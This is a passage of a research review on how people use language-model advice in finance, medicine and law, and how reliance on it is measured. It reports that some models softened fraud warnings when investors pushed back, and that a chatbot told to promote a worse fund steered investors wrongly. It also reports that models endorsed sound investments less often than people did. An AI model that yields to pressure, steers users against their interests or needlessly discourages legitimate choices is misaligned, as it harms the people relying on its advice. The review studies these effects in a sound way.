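Refusing a fraudulent offer is another decision with a clear right answer. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared seven language models with 1,201 American adults who took part in April 2026. Models and people both advised an investor on one of twelve offers. Three were ordinary products such as an index fund, three were risky but legitimate, and six were frauds or had returns too good to be true, such as 40% a year with no volatility. The investor either asked for an honest assessment at the start or sounded already convinced. If the adviser warned against the offer, the investor pushed back.

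The models took part in 3,360 conversations. In their first replies, they never endorsed a fraudulent offer, while people endorsed 13.3% of such offers when the investor was neutral and 14.1% when the investor was enthusiastic. Under pressure, the models switched to endorsing an offer in only 9 of 3,350 observations. However, some softened their warnings. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.33 points on a five-point scale after the first push.

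The models also endorsed sound investments less often than people did, 44.1% of the time compared with 78.3%. An adviser who warned against every investment would get a perfect score on fraud but might deter savers from a good index fund.

GPT-4o, one of the seven models in the test, coded all the models' answers. It was not told which model had written each answer, but it was shown how the investor had opened. Powdthavee had planned to check its coding against human coders on 200 answers but did not. Instead, a Claude model later recoded 250 answers. The two models always agreed on whether there was a warning, and usually on how strong it was. This is reassuring about clear-cut cases, although both models could make the same mistake.

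The coding matters more for the finding that people gave in to pressure. By their own account, 15.7% to 25.5% of people dropped their warning after the first push, depending on the type of fraud and how the investor had opened. The figure for models was 0% to 7.9%. When GPT-4o coded what people had written to the enthusiastic investor, only 4.1% to 12.3% counted as having dropped their warning. That coding had to exclude the 28.8% of people whose second replies were off-topic or too short, or contained no assessment, so neither figure for people allows a clean comparison with models.

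The study compares models with lay people acting as advisers, none of whom could consult a model. No participant decided whether to invest after reading a model's warning, so the study cannot show how many people a chatbot would save from fraud. It also does not show that models outperform licensed advisers, because Powdthavee did not recruit any.

### Experiments with people who had a model's advice

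The evidence on assisted financial decisions is thin. Most of the experiments involve members of the public making one decision online, for small sums.

Greubel and colleagues ran their experiment in April and May 2026. Investors chose how much to invest, then picked between the two funds, either alone or after chatting with an adviser. The adviser was either another participant or a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, and promoted a fund chosen at random. The table shows how many investors picked the better fund.

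| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated affiliation | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant, paid a commission | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% of investors picked the better fund. The same chatbot could therefore improve or worsen decisions, depending on its instructions. Telling investors that a bank stood to gain from their choice made no clear difference. In a separate check, GPT-5 mini identified the better fund 99% of the time when asked to find it, so testing the model alone would not have revealed the 34% result.

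The researchers ran the treatments on different days, which makes the comparison with unaided investors less secure than the comparison between the two columns. The stakes were also tiny. Given the experiment's odds, picking the wrong fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, while a human adviser earned £2.50 for a successful recommendation. People might check a chatbot's arithmetic more carefully if their own pension were at stake.

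*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision closer to real life. In spring 2024, 400 Korean employees with workplace pensions divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products and could revise their choice after seeing an AI system's recommendation. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o. A computer simulation of their retirement wealth determined a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios (95% interval 30% to 43%).

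The two groups ended up with different amounts of risk but no detectable difference in their *Sharpe ratio*, the return above a safe investment divided by volatility. The recommendations' Sharpe ratios differed by only 0.072, so at 37% the expected gap was less than 0.03. The calculation also assumes that past returns will continue and that the products move independently. If the products had a modest correlation of 0.2, the ranking of the two recommendations by Sharpe ratio would reverse. Everyone received AI advice, so the experiment does not test whether advice is better than none.

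In *The double-edged mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) gave 374 participants a chatbot, a search engine or no source of information before they made investment decisions with real payoffs. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it. They could also use it to confirm beliefs that the researchers had planted, even though the chatbot was not biased. An increase in investing is therefore not enough to show that people's decisions improved.

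The most detailed evidence on professionals comes from records rather than a trial. In December 2023 FactSet, a financial data platform, introduced a tool built on language models. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) uses 46,853 pairings of a report with a firm to compare analysts' reports that cited FactSet with those that did not, before and after the launch. After the launch, reports citing FactSet drew on 26% more sources and more often appeared within three days of an earnings announcement. But their earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to the comparison group.

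The loss was concentrated among analysts who covered many firms, had small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. A statistical model given the same information showed no similar loss, which suggests that the analysts had more information than they could process. However, Xue and colleagues could see only whether a report cited FactSet, not whether its author used the new tool. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25% to about 50%, so analysts may have begun using it for firms that are harder to forecast.

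There is even less evidence about professional advisers and loan officers. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of customers of a large European savings bank. According to HEC Paris, customers followed AI-based advice more when a banker was involved, and the banker did not necessarily make the advice worse. But the study used a specialised system, not a general-purpose language model.

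Su et al. (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a lending trial with 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications, in which half of the officers have an assistant built from general AI models. The main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, and the trial runs until September 2027. If the officers approve half the applications and 4% of those loans default, there will be only about 100 defaults to compare. Castro et al. (2026), in *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, plan to measure the quality of loan officers' credit assessments, but they will randomise which branches get a colleague to help with the AI tool, rather than who gets the tool. Neither registration reports results.

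### When many people use the same model

Some harms arise only when many people follow the same advice. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a sound applicant who applies to all three has a 0.1% chance of being refused everywhere. If all three rely on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%. A trial at any one lender would show a 10% error rate in either case.

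Investors who use the same model can also make the same trades at the same time. In the pension experiment, GPT-4 Turbo recommended putting 60% of the money into products graded as high or very high risk, and GPT-4o recommended 20%. Choi and colleagues found that 28% to 40% of such differences reached final portfolios. If savers in general responded the same way, replacing one model with the other would shift roughly 11% to 16% of their money between risk levels. When millions of savers move their money at once, they can move prices, and each of them then trades at a worse price than the one the recommendation was based on.

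A trial of individuals cannot detect the effect of language models on market prices. A few hundred participants trade too little to move a price. Even if they did move it, participants with and without the model would trade in the same market, so the change would affect both groups and would not show up as a difference between them.

Researchers would have to measure how similar the decisions are, because identical requests do not always produce identical advice. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio in 32 of 100 attempts, and GPT-4o did so in 16. But in *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026), models chose between borrowing more, reducing debt and doing nothing, and repeated runs agreed on 92% of decisions. A choice among three actions leaves much less room for variation than a portfolio of eleven products. Decisions would also vary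 somewhat where people adapted the advice to their own views.

Widespread use can also change the information that decisions depend on. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (2026) found that ChatGPT makes loan applications better written but reduces their soft information, the clues about a borrower that lenders find in the text rather than in the accounts. A trial that gave ChatGPT to a few borrowers might show that it helps them get loans, but once everyone uses it, good writing no longer distinguishes one applicant from another.

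AI use does not necessarily harm the market as a whole. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2026) links it to more informative trading by retail investors and smaller gaps between buying and selling prices. The paper also reports that AI-assisted posts on WallStreetBets, an online forum for retail traders, came before higher trading volume and volatility. But those posts followed surges in buying, so excitement about a stock may have caused both the posts and the volatility.

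To measure the effects of many lenders or investors using the same model, researchers have to compare whole markets. They could introduce a lending assistant in some towns and not in others, then count the creditworthy applicants in each town whom every local lender refused. This is much harder for shares, because investors everywhere trade them in the same market. Regulators could at least track how closely the portfolios of people using the same model overlap, and how many of those people change their holdings when the provider updates the model.

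## Which people, tools and working conditions to compare

How useful a language model appears depends on what researchers compare it with and which outcome they measure. Researchers call each group whose decisions they compare an *arm*. In the invented trial below, lawyers judge whether contract clauses are enforceable. Those who can consult a model as well as their usual legal databases judge 78% of the clauses correctly.

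| Other arm | Correct | What a comparison with 78% shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer with no aids | 66% | The databases and the model together add 12 points |
| Lawyer with the usual databases | 72% | Adding the model to current practice gains 6 points |
| Lawyer with the databases and a colleague's opinion | 80% | The model helps slightly less than a colleague |
| Model alone | 84% | Leaving the decision to the lawyer costs 6 points |

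The model's seller could truthfully advertise a 12-point gain, although half of it comes from databases the lawyers already had. A law firm whose lawyers must sign every opinion should compare the lawyers' 78% with the model to their 72% without it, because the firm needs to know whether the model improves their work. A company deciding whether a lawyer needs to review its routine contracts should compare the 78% to the model's 84% alone. The lawyers and model together did not achieve *complementary performance*, which means doing better than either alone, because their 78% exceeds the 72% but not the 84%.

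A study arm in which people consult a colleague instead of the model helps explain why the model improves decisions. People who read advice also take a second look at the case, and may notice a mistake that the advice didn't cover. If a colleague's opinion, or being asked to reconsider, improves decisions as much as the model does, the model's knowledge is probably not the main cause. The model may still be worth having, since it is available at any hour and costs less.

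The model-alone arm is easy to misread because the model decides alone but still depends on a person's work. In a written medical case, somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which facts to record.

### The GPT-4 diagnosis trial

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial in which GPT-4 outscored the doctors who could consult it. It ran in December 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but later researchers designed their studies partly in response to the trial.

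Fifty American physicians took part, 26 senior and 24 still in specialist training. All could use their ordinary resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. A randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT, and the researchers told the others not to use language models. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training.

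For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers with a rubric, without knowing which arm each answer came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between physicians and between cases, the gap was 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8). Physicians with GPT-4 were about 82 seconds faster per case, but this could also be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, an estimated 16 points higher than physicians without it after adjustment (95% interval 2 to 30).

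These results show that access to GPT-4 did not greatly improve the physicians' scores on these cases, but it may still have had some effect. Goh and colleagues planned the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, and the interval just reaches 8. The odds that the final diagnosis was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0, so a substantial benefit is possible. The model's own score is also uncertain because it comes from three attempts at each of six cases. That score, 92%, is the share of rubric points earned rather than of correct diagnoses, and the rubric partly rewards thoroughness.

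Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts and that training or ready-made prompts might help, but no arm of the trial received either. Physicians who used language models more than once a month gained an estimated 5 points and the others lost half a point, but the intervals (−7 to 16 and −8 to 7) are far too wide to show that experience matters.

Other explanations fit the scores equally well. The physicians may have left out facts that the researchers' prompt included. They may have received the right answer and rejected it, or accepted it and written it up less fully. A study arm that used the researchers' prompt would test the first possibility. Testing the others would require comparing the model's replies in the saved conversations with the physicians' final answers.

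### Where members of the public lost information

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison with 1,298 British adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, the participants imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors. They chose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they considered relevant. The study randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control arm, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

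When researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

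On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with people, compared with 94.9% when they had the whole scenario. That is a drop of about 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the models' replies and people's final answers.

Part of the first loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

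The second loss arose because people could not tell which of the models' suggestions were good. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Listing fewer conditions also gave them fewer chances to include a relevant one.

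Replacing the participants with a second language model that plays the patient would cost much less, but in the study by Bean and colleagues it would have missed most of the problem. When they tried this with GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were also not the ones that were hard for real people.

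Professionals are likely to leave out less relevant information than laypeople when they describe a case to the model, since a doctor, for example, knows which symptoms matter. They are also better able to judge the reply. But they do not always recognise a correct suggestion, as later trials with doctors show.

### Whether the doctor or the model goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the cases and scoring from the GPT-4 diagnosis trial to test a tool designed for collaboration. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticise both analyses. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first with ordinary resources, then read the model's analysis and could revise their answers.

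| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, before a second opinion from the model | 75% |
| The same doctors after the second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's opinion first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The trial had no separate arm without the model. The gap between 75% and 85% is still between randomised groups, although the group that scored 75% knew it could revise its answers. The gap between 75% and 82% is between the same doctors' scores before and after they used the model, so it includes any benefit of looking at the case twice. The paper gives the score for the model alone as 87% in the results but 90% in the abstract.

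Showing the model's opinion first led to scores 3.0 points higher overall (interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had planned to detect a difference of 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. For the final diagnosis and next steps alone, scores were 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

Doctors who see the model's advice first risk *anchoring*, which means staying too close to the first opinion they encounter. Everett and colleagues found signs that the model anchors too. They told it to disregard the doctor's view, but when it received the doctor's answers together with the case, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases. When it analysed the case before receiving those answers, this happened in 3%. The difference is large, although the comparison covers only 58 cases and the researchers added it after the trial. A hospital that wants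 an independent second opinion can have the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and show the doctor that analysis only after the doctor has answered.

Everett and colleagues attribute the better results to the collaborative design rather than to a better model. Their trial cannot establish this, because no arm used an ordinary chatbot. The doctors also used generative AI more often than those in the earlier trial, with about 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16%. And a facilitator showed them how to paste the whole case into the tool, which alone could have prevented much of the loss that Bean and colleagues found at the start of conversations.

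### How other aids and the interface change the result

The gain was much larger in a trial with specialists and a newer model. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) recruited 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose complex written cases. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%.

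Bentegeac and colleagues give several possible reasons for the difference from the GPT-4 trial: the cases were harder, the doctors without AI had no other sources of information, and the advice was a fixed text that required no prompting. A kidney specialist with a difficult patient would normally look things up, so the 20-point gain probably overstates what GPT-5 would add to ordinary practice.

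The same trial shows why a separate arm without the model is worth including. Doctors in the AI arm first answered unaided, and their top three diagnoses included the right one in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the other arm. Chance may explain some of this gap, but doctors who know that help is coming may also try less hard. With advice, they improved by 32 points over their own first answers but scored only 20 points higher than the doctors who never saw advice. The trial by Everett and colleagues gives less reason to suspect low effort, since its doctors' first answers scored about as well as those of the unassisted physicians in the GPT-4 trial.

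In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. A more accurate model could not have helped with those 93, because the correct suggestion was already on the screen.

Written cases leave out the conversation in which a doctor collects the facts. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. In 140 of these, chosen at random, an assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform, without the doctor having to type anything. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

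After adjustment, the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6). The doctor's first choice was right 9.2 points more often with the assistant, but that difference could be due to chance. Cusacovich and colleagues did not allow outside aids in either condition, and they say the comparison does not represent usual care.

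The study also compared the model alone with the assisted doctors and found no clear difference. The interval for the odds ratio, from 0.45 to 3.44, is too wide to show that the two were equally good. The model alone also still depended on the doctor, because it received only the information that the doctor's questions had drawn out of the patient. If the doctor never asked about a recent flight, the model would have lacked that clue too.

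Doctors seemed to gain most on difficult cases, with an estimated effect of 43.9 points for the hardest quarter and −7.7 points for the easiest. However, the researchers measured difficulty by how often unassisted doctors failed in the same study, which biases the comparison. There were 120 unassisted consultations across 40 cases, or about three per case. If those few doctors happened to miss the diagnosis, the case counted as hard, and assisted doctors would look better on it even if the assistant were useless. On easy cases, the same bias makes assisted doctors look worse. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. A better test would have other doctors rate the cases' difficulty in advance.

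### Training, time pressure and optional use

Inexperienced people may have more to gain from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a model chose the right main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without, and none of the unassisted students chose correctly in one of the cases. It is hard to judge the effect of experience by comparing trials, because they use different cases and models. Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear effect of experience within their own trial, but it was too small to rule one out. An evaluation should recruit people who resemble the tool's intended users.

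The effect of training people to use the model needs to be measured separately. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and others in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors who had completed a course on AI scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one. These scores don't show how much the course contributed. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who have the model and the course with people who have only the model, as the Pakistani study did when it gave some judges JudgeGPT with only a general course. The result would be useful because adding training to an existing tool may be cheaper than buying a better one.

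None of these medical trials randomised time pressure. In the copilot study, the assistant's benefit appeared smaller when doctors had recently seen more patients, but this could be chance (p = 0.08). It would fit the records of financial analysts, whose forecasts suffered most when they had many firms to cover. The assistant also lengthened consultations by 35 seconds (10.7%), which adds more than 15 minutes to a day with 30 patients. Researchers could randomly give participants five or fifteen minutes per case to learn whether a tool still helps when doctors are rushed.

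Results also depend on whether people have to consult the model. If a tool raises accuracy by 10 points in the cases where doctors consult it, and they consult it in 30% of cases, average accuracy rises by only 3 points. A trial with compulsory advice could report a gain several times larger than a hospital would see from an optional tool. Such a trial could also understate the benefit of an optional tool, because doctors may consult it mainly when they are stuck, and compulsory advice on easy cases may only waste time or introduce mistakes.

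People are more likely to use a tool when they are taking part in a study. In the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, using the model was optional, yet all 22 physicians whose conversations survive used it. In the Pakistani courts, by contrast, the number of active accounts fell by two-thirds in 14 months. A hospital considering an optional tool therefore needs a trial in which use is optional and which lasts long enough for the novelty to wear off. The trial should compare everyone who had access to the tool, whether or not they used it, with everyone who did not have access.

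People who are required to consult a model still make some choices about how they use it. Everett and colleagues required doctors to submit each case to the model but let them decide whether to discuss it further. Of the doctors who received the model's opinion second, 33% asked no follow-up questions, compared with 11% of those who received it first. All of the 33% still changed at least one answer, so the number of follow-up questions is a poor measure of the model's influence.

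### When a person and a model can beat either alone

Better training or a better interface can only help if the model adds something the person does not already have. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express this condition mathematically. Let H be what the person knows and A the model's advice. The value v of any information is how much it would reduce the expected loss from errors if someone used it perfectly. The *marginal value* of the advice is then

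v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

the value of having both, minus the value of what the person knew already. A model can be very accurate and still have almost no marginal value for an expert who has read the same evidence.

A doctor and a model together can also justify a treatment that neither could justify alone. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a model each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, flags from both mean an 83% chance. So if treatment is justified only above 50%, both must flag the patient. If the model flagged exactly the same patients as the doctor, two flags would still mean only a 6.5% chance.

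People do not use advice perfectly, so Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty:

actual gain = v(A | H) − penalty for misusing the advice.

The equation holds for squared error and some related measures. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, people do worse with the model than without it.

One way to misuse advice is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. The doctor reads the X-ray and puts the chance at 70%, and a model given the same X-ray also estimates 70%. The right answer is still 70%. A doctor who treats the two opinions as independent multiplies the odds and arrives at 84%, which might justify an operation that 70% would not.

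Amin and colleagues work out how the harm from this habit changes with the *overlap*, the share of the model's information that the person already has. Even a weak model helps if the overlap is below one half, but above that a weak model makes decisions worse and only a sufficiently strong one helps. For a person whose own information is as precise as the general knowledge they started with, the formulas imply that at 30% overlap the person and model together do better than either would alone, as long as the model is less than about 2.2 times as precise as the person. At 70% overlap, the model has to be between 0.8 and 1.06 times as precise. The person does better alone if the model is below that range, and the model does better alone if it is above it.

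These thresholds are theoretical and assume that people double-count shared evidence and never learn to stop. The kidney specialists mostly erred in the opposite direction, leaving 93 wrong answers uncorrected despite correct advice. But the general point about overlap holds whichever bias people have. The copilot study suggests that overlap can be considerable. In 19 of the 47 unassisted consultations where the assistant's suggestion, hidden from the doctor, was wrong, the doctor made the same mistake.

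*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate the marginal value of a model's advice from data. Researchers record each person's first judgement, the model's advice and the correct answer. They fit one statistical model that predicts the correct answer from the first judgement, and another that also uses the advice. The marginal value is the difference in payoff between the best decisions based on each set of predictions. To avoid overstating it, they have to calculate it on cases left out of the fitting. If the difference is small, the evaluator should look for a different model. If it is large but people's decisions don't improve, the problem is how they use the advice.

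In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, 421 Americans estimated house prices, first alone and then with a prediction from one of two statistical models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them, which gave it about twice the marginal value of the other on their percentage-error measure. Yet it reduced people's errors only slightly more, by 6.24 percentage points compared with 5.96.

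The advantage appeared only with a new kind of explanation, which highlighted where the model's prediction added information to people's own judgement. When people saw these highlights, errors fell by 6.94 points with the first model and 5.31 with the second. Judging by the averages, the second model, which had less to add, helped slightly more without the highlights. The information a model can add therefore limits how much people can gain from its advice, but they may gain less.

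The gap between potential and actual gain was larger when people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Guo and colleagues calculated that a model's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements about 15%. After people had seen the model's predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%. Neither experiment involved language models or professionals, but the method would work with both.

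### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of earlier experiments. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.07 to 0.39). It also found that combining the two brought gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better.

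This result can occur even when AI improves people's decisions. In the nephrology trial, GPT-5 raised the doctors' accuracy by 20 points, but their accuracy with it was still 20 points below that of the better performer alone. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination if researchers pick the better performer after seeing the results. If a person and an AI are equally accurate and a study measures each with a standard error of 4 points, the higher of the two scores will be about 2 points too high on average, by chance.

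The evidence is also old. The search covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and GPT-4 came out only in March 2023, so very few of the experiments can have used a language model like it. Older systems often gave advice as a single label or number, which a person could not question or ask the system to justify. But later trials with GPT-4 and GPT-5 fit the pattern of losses where the AI is stronger, because doctors using the model scored lower than the model alone.

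A 2026 reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argues that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Most lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Those that gave feedback had somewhat better results. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with better joint performance when people also had feedback, and with worse performance when they did not. The studies differed in other ways, so only an experiment that randomises feedback could show that it was the cause. Feedback would be easier to provide to doctors, who may get a laboratory result the next day, than to loan officers.

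## Measuring whether people follow advice when they should

*Trust* is a person's attitude towards a tool, while *reliance* is how often the person adopts the tool's advice when it differs from their first judgement. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to report it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people rated their trust in an AI system from 0 to 10 after every decision, once they knew whether they and the system had been right.

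Such ratings cannot replace a record of what people do. A lawyer with ten minutes left before a filing deadline may use a draft from a tool she distrusts. A doctor may think highly of a tool that has always agreed with him, then overrule it the first time it disagrees. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label did not change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice. Its own experiment therefore separately measures what people thought of the AI, whether they noticed its influence, and how much their decisions changed.

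### First judgement, advice, final decision

To tell whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. Many experiments use a protocol called the *judge-advisor system*. As *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it, the person makes a prediction, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. In that paper's experiment, participants also stated their confidence before and after the advice, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read the advice.

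In the invented example below, a doctor judges 1,000 yes-or-no cases in this way, with advice from a language model, and never changes an answer the model agrees with.

| First judgement and advice | Cases | Doctor switches to the model's answer | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 660 | – | 660 |
| Only the doctor right | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Only the model right | 190 | 120 | 120 |
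| Both wrong | 60 | – | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | 820 |

The doctor's final decisions match the model's answer in 890 cases, but this overstates reliance because the doctor's first judgement, made before seeing the advice, already matched in 720 of them. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) explains that the first judgement lets researchers distinguish a person who recognised good advice from one who already had the same answer. Only the 280 cases where the doctor and the model first disagreed provide evidence of reliance, and the doctor switched to the model's answer in 170 of them (61%).

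*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) use the same two measures of whether those switches were correct, following earlier work by Schemmer and others.

relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgements that met right advice = 120/190 = 63%

relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept against wrong advice / all right first judgements that met wrong advice = 40/90 = 44%

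The doctor's final accuracy is 82%. That is better than the 75% the doctor achieved alone, but worse than the model's 85%.

Neither measure means much without the other. Someone who adopted 70% of the model's answers at random would score about 70% on relative AI reliance and 30% on relative self-reliance. The two scores add up to about 100% for anyone who switches at random, however often they switch, so a higher total shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. The doctor's total is 108%, so that ability is slight. If the doctor had chosen the 170 switches at random, they would have ended with the right answer in about 151 of the 280 disagreements, instead of 160.

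### How asking for a first judgement changes behaviour

People may treat advice differently once they have committed to an answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw an image-recognition model's findings together with the X-ray. The other had to record provisional diagnoses before seeing the model's findings and could then revise them.

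The radiologists who gave a diagnosis before seeing the model's agreed with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised their diagnoses. They rated the model as less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

The model was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its answer immediately gained only slightly because they also adopted more of its mistakes. The effect may be smaller in routine work, since Fogliato and colleagues deliberately chose many images on which earlier experts had disagreed. The timing of the model's answer made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

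*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises similar results from other studies. People who decide first follow wrong advice less often, but experts who decide first may also ignore advice that is better than their own judgement. *Thinking Twice* (2026) presents deciding first as a way to encourage reflection, and proposes that people will solve more brain teasers if they try them alone before using generative AI. Asking for a first judgement is therefore an intervention as well as a measurement, so a hospital whose doctors will see the model's advice immediately cannot assume that they will behave like doctors who had to answer first.

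Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to work without the model and others to see its advice from the start. In the invented example, the unaided group would give the model's answer in 660 of the 850 cases where the model is right, and the assisted group in 780. The advice would therefore produce 120 of a possible 190 extra agreements, which again gives a relative AI reliance of 63%. In the 150 cases where the model is wrong, agreement would rise from 60 to 110, so the assisted group would lose 50 of the unaided group's 90 right judgements. This calculation assumes that nobody abandons an answer because the model agrees with it. It works only for groups, not individual doctors, but nobody in the assisted group has to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

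### How good the decisions could have been

No doctor could score 100% on both measures without knowing the correct answers in advance. A fairer standard is what a perfectly rational person could have achieved with the same information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how to calculate this standard and find where people fall short of it. Their rational decision-maker sees the case, the person's first judgement and the model's recommendation, then chooses whichever of the two answers has the higher expected payoff. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the average payoff is the same as accuracy.

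Suppose the model marks each recommendation as high or low confidence. In the 280 disagreements, the marks turn out as follows.

| Model's confidence | Disagreements | Model right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| Low | 80 | 20 | 60 |

The calculation starts with a *baseline*, the best result from using the same source for every case. Always using the doctor's first judgement gives 75% and always using the model's answer gives 85%, so the baseline is 85%.

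The *benchmark* is the best result available from choosing case by case. When the model's confidence is high, it is right in 85% of disagreements, so a rational decision-maker follows it. When its confidence is low, it is right in only 25%, so a rational decision-maker keeps the first judgement. This rule gets 660 + 170 + 60 = 890 cases right, or 89%. The difference between benchmark and baseline, here 4 percentage points, is the most that combining the doctor and the model can add.

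The rule adopts the model's answer in 200 of the 280 disagreements, or 71%, which Guo and colleagues call the *appropriate reliance level*. They define over-reliance as following the model more often than this, and under-reliance as following it less often. The doctor follows it 61% of the time, which is under-reliance.

The next step is to find the best result for someone who follows the model exactly as often as the doctor did. A rational decision-maker with only 170 switches would use them on the disagreements where the model is most likely to be right compared with the first judgement. All 170 would then be in high-confidence cases, and about 144.5 of them would be right. The first judgement would be right in about 4.5 of the remaining 30 high-confidence cases and in 60 of the low-confidence cases. Adding the 660 cases where both were right gives a total of 869, or 86.9%.

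The shortfall of 7 points between the benchmark and the doctor's 82% therefore has two parts:

- The doctor loses 2.1 points (89 − 86.9) by following the model too seldom. This is the *reliance loss*.
- The doctor loses 4.9 points (86.9 − 82) by following it in the wrong cases. This is the *discrimination loss*.

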